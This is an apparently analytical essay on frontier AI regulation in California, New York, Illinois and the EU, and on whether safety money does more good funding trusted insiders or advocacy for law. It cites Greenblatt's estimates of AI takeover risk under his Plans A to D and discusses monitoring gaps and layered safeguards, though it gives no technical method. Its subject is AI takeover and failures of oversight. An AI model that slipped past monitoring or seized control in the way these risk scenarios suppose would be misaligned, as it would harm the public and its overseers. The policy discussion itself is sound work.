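California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that California's SB 53 came first, after lobbying by the technology industry had weakened it. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework but gives the state no clear power to halt a model.

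The EU's AI Act gives regulators stronger powers. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable models have had to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand information, test a model itself, fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, and restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. But the act mostly excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, so it may largely not apply to a model that an American company keeps for its own use.

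On 7 December, California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act. Her office's summary, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), says it is unclear whether any incident of the past year, including the attack on Hugging Face, met SB 53's reporting threshold. AB 1 would cover such incidents and require a report within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. Its strictest rules would apply to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research.

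| | Assessing risk | Outside testing | Waiting period | Power to halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force | Large developers publish how they do it | Companies describe any testers they use | None | None |
| EU AI Act, in force | Required for the most capable models | The Commission can test a model | None | The Commission can take a model off the European market |
| AB 1, introduced | Required before internal use and before release | The state assigns embedded evaluators to large developers | Left to a separate bill | Emergency orders to contain an incident |
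| Amodei's outline | Required at the start of training and of internal use | Government or licensed testers, plus embedded evaluators | 60 to 90 days at first | Training, internal use and release |

SB 27, a separate bill, is much more aggressive. Mowshowitz explains in *RTFB* (2026) that it would limit the share of computing power a company spends on AI research, set minimum spending on safety and security, and delay the use of new models for AI research. It might also limit how capable models become, with the government deciding how those limits change. He supports both bills, though he wants technical problems in AB 1 fixed. He says he would not have supported anything like SB 27 a year earlier.

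Neither bill has passed. California's attorney general is co-sponsoring both, which he rarely does, so they have unusually strong support for such new bills. A bill that passes in 2027 will normally take effect on 1 January 2028, unless two-thirds of legislators vote to treat it as urgent. Congress could also block parts of both bills. The draft federal bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would override state laws on AI model development for three years, but they had not formally introduced it when Newsweek published *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

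### Rules that need somebody inside

Suppose the law requires a 60-day wait, and on day 20 an engineer uses the new model to fix a bug in the code for training the next one. Nobody outside the company would notice. Anthropic's voluntary version allows safety and security work with the new model during the wait, so an inspector would also have to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable, even though the two often share code. Someone would have to read the usage logs, ask the engineer what the fix was for, and know enough to judge her answer.

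A cap on computing power is also hard to verify from outside a company. An inspector could estimate how many chips the company owns by looking at its purchases and electricity use, but couldn't tell from them whether a particular cluster is serving customers or training the company's next model. A one-hour reporting deadline achieves little if the staff on duty don't recognise the incident, and an emergency order needs engineers who know how to carry it out.

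The other rules would rely partly on embedded evaluators. Under AB 1, the state would assign them, so a company could not choose its own evaluators, and it could not end the arrangement after a bad report. An employee who can safely contact the state would provide a second source of evidence.

### Plans A, B, C and D

In October 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, ranked plans for dealing with misalignment by how much political will they need. Plan A is a strong international agreement with real enforcement and a slowdown. In Plan B the US government helps its companies gain time for safety. In Plan C the leading company uses its lead to work on safety without much government help. In Plan D perhaps ten people inside each company try to put safety measures in place.

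Greenblatt's Plan D relies on a few insiders. Shlegeris's scenario of ten worried employees, which grew partly out of conversations with Greenblatt, describes the same situation from the insiders' point of view.

Greenblatt tentatively put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% under Plan D and 7% under Plan A, according to *The current bottleneck is political will*. He later estimated about 19% for Plan A, which narrows the gap but still makes a takeover more than twice as likely under Plan D. These are one researcher's untestable judgements. The gap also doesn't measure what the ten people in Plan D achieve. That would require comparing Plan D with a company that has no such people.

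One plan can also lead to another. Employees who persuade a chief executive to spend the company's lead on safety help it move from Plan D towards Plan C. Anthropic's training delay and 14-day wait are small steps of this kind. Amodei's outline would add government authority. His dispute with Lifland is largely about whether the world needs Plan A.

### Do the safeguards add up?

*We need breadth-first AI safety plans* distinguishes plans that need every condition to hold from plans that need only one of several. It counts eight conditions in Google's April 2025 safety plan and argues that the plan fails if any one of them fails. If each had an independent 90% chance of holding, all eight would hold only 43% of the time. Layered safeguards are attractive because a disaster happens only if every layer fails.

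Suppose technical safeguards fail on 10% of launches and people in key positions catch 25% of those failures, the rate estimated earlier for five insiders who share a source of warnings. Then 7.5% of launches end in an uncaught failure.

But that calculation assumes that people are just as likely to catch a technical failure as any other problem. Haste can make both safeguards worse at once. In the following example, with invented numbers, half of all launches are rushed:

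| | Rushed launches | Unhurried launches | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safeguards fail | 18% | 2% | 10% |
| People would catch a failure | 5% | 45% | 25% |
| An uncaught failure | 17.1% | 1.1% | 9.1% |

The averages are the same as before, but 9.1% of launches now end in an uncaught failure. People are good at catching failures here, but mostly on launches where failures are rare. If both safeguards always failed under haste or secrecy, nearly the full 10% would get through.

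The Hugging Face incident may fit this pattern. If executives did set aside warnings about a gap in monitoring because the tests had to move quickly, haste contributed to the failure of both the technical safeguard and the human one.

Regulation can help by reducing the number of rushed launches. Doubling people's chance of catching a failure, to 10% on rushed launches and 90% on the others, would lower the overall figure from 9.1% to 8.2%. A law that halved the number of rushed launches would lower it to 5.1%, even if people got no better at catching failures. This assumes that companies use the extra time well, since a launch would still be rushed if the company spent a compulsory 60-day wait preparing its marketing.

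### The case for spending on people first

A company can appoint a safety lead within weeks, while California's bills may not take effect until 2028. Mowshowitz thinks recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. If he is right, the people already at the companies may have to make the most important decisions before any new law applies.

People also make the other safeguards work. If Shlegeris is right that companies are neglecting dozens of known measures, one more person implementing them may achieve more than one more researcher looking for new ones. The same person can tell legislators which rules a company could easily evade. Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information they need, and an experienced insider is one of the few people who can supply it.

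Where such people choose to work may also influence rival companies. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. This account is flattering to Anthropic, and Mowshowitz worries that some candidates might name a practice just to fit in. But companies have an obvious reason to find out why they lost a researcher whose skills are scarce.

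Employing people is also cheap by the industry's standards. Paying 100 evaluators for a year would cost less than half as much as the one-week launch delay in the earlier example.

### The case against

Companies' neglect of known safety measures can also be a reason to favor regulation over trusted employees. By Shlegeris's account, companies lack the time and appetite for these measures, and ten employees with little political capital cannot supply either. A law can, because it also applies to rivals, so a cautious company loses less ground to them. A law also doesn't depend on a particular person keeping her job and staying willing to push for caution.

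The money might therefore do more good in politics. *The current bottleneck is political will* cites a 2025 estimate that American AI governance had the equivalent of about 203 full-time researchers and 56 full-time advocates. Its author wants at least as many advocates as researchers. The author, who runs a think tank that does this kind of advocacy, acknowledges the conflict of interest.

Spending on trusted people could delay a law if their presence reassures politicians who already want to leave safety to the companies. In September Sacks told CBS News that fears about AI were becoming "a panic", and the network summarised his position in the title *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026). An evaluator who can report problems but not stop them may improve safety less than the political pressure for a law would have done if her presence had not eased it.

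The strength of this objection depends on where the money would go. xAI has a tiny safety staff, so one more capable person could make a difference there, if the company were willing to hire her. At OpenAI, the same salary would probably do more good if it were spent helping to pass a law that makes the company act on what its safety staff already know.
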